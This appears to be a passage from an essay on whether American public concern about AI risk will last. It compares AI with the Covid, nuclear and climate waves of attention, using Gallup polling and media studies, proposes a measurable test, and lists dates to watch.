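| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| June 2020 | 20% |
| March 2021 | 25% |
| June 2021 | 8% |
| July 2021 | 12% |
| January 2022 | 20% |
| February 2022 | 13% |
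| March 2022 | 3% |

The April 2020 figure was among the highest Gallup (2021) had recorded for any issue. It fell by more than half within two months, although the pandemic was far from over. It then stayed at 20% or higher until the following spring, according to The Hill and Gallup.

The low of June 2021 came when cases and deaths were also low, and the share rose again with later outbreaks. To that extent Americans were responding to real conditions, which Downs would not have expected. The collapse in early 2022 is harder to interpret. Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022) reports that over the same two months mentions of inflation rose from 8% to 17%, and mentions of Russia and Ukraine from almost nothing to 9%. These concerns seem to have displaced Covid, but a huge winter outbreak was also ending, so people had less reason to name it.

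Americans still cared about the pandemic when pollsters asked about it directly. beSpacific's *Public's Top Priority for 2022* (2022) reproduces a Pew survey from early that year in which 60% called dealing with the coronavirus a top priority, down from 78% a year before. Republicans lost interest fastest, and in June 2021, 4% of them named the pandemic as the most important problem, compared with 12% of Democrats.

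All this attention led to less preparation for the next pandemic than one might expect. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years. Inflation and the war in Ukraine followed only months later, and Congress never funded most of the proposal. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left the difficult rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later. The United States, which was leaving the organization, took no part.

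### How long risk stays in the news

The nuclear, climate and Covid waves were unusually big, so they are a misleading guide to what normally happens when a danger makes the news. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 American articles from January 2000 to July 2021 that contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "harm" or "threat". Software sorted the articles into 32 topics, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. They counted a story as a major event if it had at least two days of abnormally heavy coverage within 30 days, with 15 or more articles on each of those days.

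Only 14 events in more than twenty years qualified, and they stayed in the news for an average of 40 days. The shortest, about relations between the United States and Asia, lasted two days, and the longest, about Covid's effect on sport and entertainment, lasted 169. Technology made up 6% of the coverage and had one major event, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Swine flu, Ebola and the big data breaches at companies such as Equifax and Yahoo didn't qualify.

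Coverage spread widely from one news category to others in only two cases, the "War on Terror" and Covid. News about Covid moved from health into schools, jobs, sport and business, while coverage of the opioid crisis and women's health fell. Coverage of AI could plausibly spread the same way, because AI already appears in stories about schools, jobs, war and medicine. But the Covid stories were all about the effects of one virus, while readers may see no connection between a chatbot lawsuit and a warning about extinction.

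The study period ends before ChatGPT's release, and the method suits sudden events better than slow ones. Its 14 events accounted for only about 3% of the articles. Most risk news is routine, so the baseline may depend more on the amount of ordinary coverage between incidents than on the size of the peaks.

### How AI differs

AI companies release new systems every few months, but rapid progress may not be enough to keep people alert. Nuclear weapons also improved quickly after 1963. The United States developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads each, and most people paid no attention because they couldn't see it happening. People can see AI improving, at least for now, because they use it themselves. That could change if companies increasingly keep their most capable models to themselves, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This may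 be the safe thing to do, but it would hide the most dangerous systems from the public, much as the test ban hid nuclear explosions.

Daily use of AI could raise or lower public attention to its risks. The financier Bernard Baruch warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions", and chatbots give people a friendlier picture of AI than extinction warnings do, much as the "peaceful atom" did for nuclear physics. But people who use a technology every day notice when it fails, and Americans' worry about AI hasn't fallen as they have used it more. The comparison with nuclear technology is limited because people didn't use it themselves every day.

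AI's makers are not the first to warn about their own technology, since atomic scientists did so in 1946. They differ more from fossil fuel companies, which spent decades casting doubt on climate science. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman would find it awkward to cast doubt on AI's risks after all they have said. But they can still reassure people, and the accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 could have that effect. The accord is voluntary, unlike the nuclear test ban, which bound the countries that signed it, but voters might still conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem.

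AI safety groups might keep some public attention on AI risk between waves, but SANE shows that a group can survive by switching to whatever its members now care about most. A group that warned of extinction in 2026 could easily be campaigning about jobs by 2029.

Party loyalty would probably keep a core of people concerned about AI risk but limit how far that concern could spread. Concern about AI ending humanity has already risen mostly among liberals. If it becomes a Democratic cause, committed Democrats may keep naming it as a concern in years when it gets little attention, but Republicans will have a reason to dismiss it, and coverage may depend on who is president.

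### A definition that can be checked

People will disagree about whether attention to AI has lasted unless they first agree on a test. One reasonable test uses Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem. Attention would count as lasting if an average of at least 5% of Americans named AI over twelve consecutive months before the end of 2030, and at least 3% named it in each of those months.

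Without the monthly minimum, a single shock could pass, because one month at 45% and eleven at just over 1% average 5%. The 5% threshold is high enough to stand out from random variation in a sample of about 1,200 people, but it isn't extreme. In March 2022, 5% named race relations or immigration. Covid passed in its first year, when it never fell below 20%. Climate change, at around 1%, would fail despite decades of coverage. Technology was also at 1% in September 2026, and some of those answers may not have been about AI.

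The test would work only if Gallup reported AI separately, and even then it would measure concern about AI in general. AI could pass solely because people were worried about layoffs, so measuring concern about extinction would also require looking at the reasons people give.

In the October 2027 chapter of the scenario *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. That is well above the threshold and about twenty times the share who named technology in September 2026. In the scenario, though, AI takes over AI research during the year, so a less dramatic 2027 should presumably produce a much lower number.

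### The case for persistence

The best reason to expect lasting attention is that AI may start to affect people more, as fallout did in the 1950s. Jain similarly compares AI with abortion, arguing that voters will care about AI once they see its effects in their own lives. A third of people in Public First's 15-country poll expected AI to be among their top concerns over the next five years.

Politicians have also taken some steps that give the subject a permanent place in politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September to ban superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The rival political committees also have money to spend on future elections, although the industry's side may prefer to talk about China.

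Campaigners point out that protests about AI are growing. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last." He was describing a demonstration in London in February 2026 that drew about 300 people. The British marches against nuclear weapons drew up to 150,000 at their height, according to Peace Magazine, so the AI protests could grow for years and still be small by comparison.

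### The case for another decline

SmarterArticles argues that Americans believe AI is dangerous but don't act on it. A YouGov survey in October 2025 found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, so the belief was common long before Coxon resigned, yet it had produced no mass movement. That supports the argument, but the blog also claims that nobody responded to the September alarm, and its evidence for this includes the February protest and a March Gallup survey, which both came months before the alarm.

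The New York Times essay that Antena 3 summarised places AI with climate change and Covid in a series of apocalyptic fears that have gripped Americans. It acknowledges that predictions about AI's progress in programming and mathematics have been strikingly good. Predictions about everything else have been less accurate. Amodei said in 2025 that unemployment might reach 20% within a few years, but a year later it was very low. Other forecasters had suggested AI could raise economic growth to 30% or more a year, but American growth was under 2%. People who hear enough predictions like these may stop listening, even if the forecasters were wrong only about the timing.

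Successful precautions can have the same effect. The essay notes that Covid cases didn't keep growing exponentially, partly because people stayed at home and governments acted, and that many people now remember the early alarm as exaggerated. If safety work prevents an AI disaster, the people who warned of it may look equally foolish.

The record of older issues supports this side on the Gallup test. Nuclear war and Covid both reached very high salience, but nuclear testing had put radioactive material in the milk supply and Covid had closed schools. Climate change, which harmed most Americans less obviously, never came close to that level. AI will probably fail the test unless it causes harm that ordinary voters can see. But it could fail and still get far more coverage than it did before 2022, just as climate change got far more coverage for years after 2019 than it had before.

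### Dates to watch

Several of the best-known warnings come with deadlines. These and the American elections will show whether people still care:

| Date | Event | Would favour persistence | Would favour decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new Congress meets, and unpassed bills lapse | Members of both parties back a new bill on superintelligence | Nobody reintroduces the Sanders–Casar bill, or hardly anyone supports it |
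| September 2027 | Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months for a swarm of agents able to take over the internet ends | A serious incident that people notice outside the technology press | The date passes and journalists mention it mainly to mock him |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | Candidates in both parties compete over how to control AI | AI comes up only as part of jobs or China |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | At least 5% of voters choose AI as their top issue in exit polls | AI comes last again, as it did in 2026 |
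| End of 2029 | Coxon's deadline passes | Worry stays level or rises | Worry drops within months |
| May 2030 | Amodei's five years for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs end | Widespread job losses among young graduates | A normal job market |

Coxon and Amodei both said what *could* happen, so reaching these dates safely wouldn't prove either of them wrong. But it would make the next warning less convincing to the public.

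The quiet months will be at least as informative as the elections. If extinction searches settle at a higher share of all AI searches than in 2025, and no new incident explains the increase, the baseline has probably risen. If a minor break-in by AI agents in 2028 gets as much coverage as a similar one in 2026, that would also suggest that editors haven't tired of the subject.

A treaty would be the hardest outcome to interpret. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI and Americans then stopped naming it as a problem, AI would fail the test of lasting attention whether the treaty had made Americans safer or, like the 1963 nuclear test ban, had mostly made the danger less visible.
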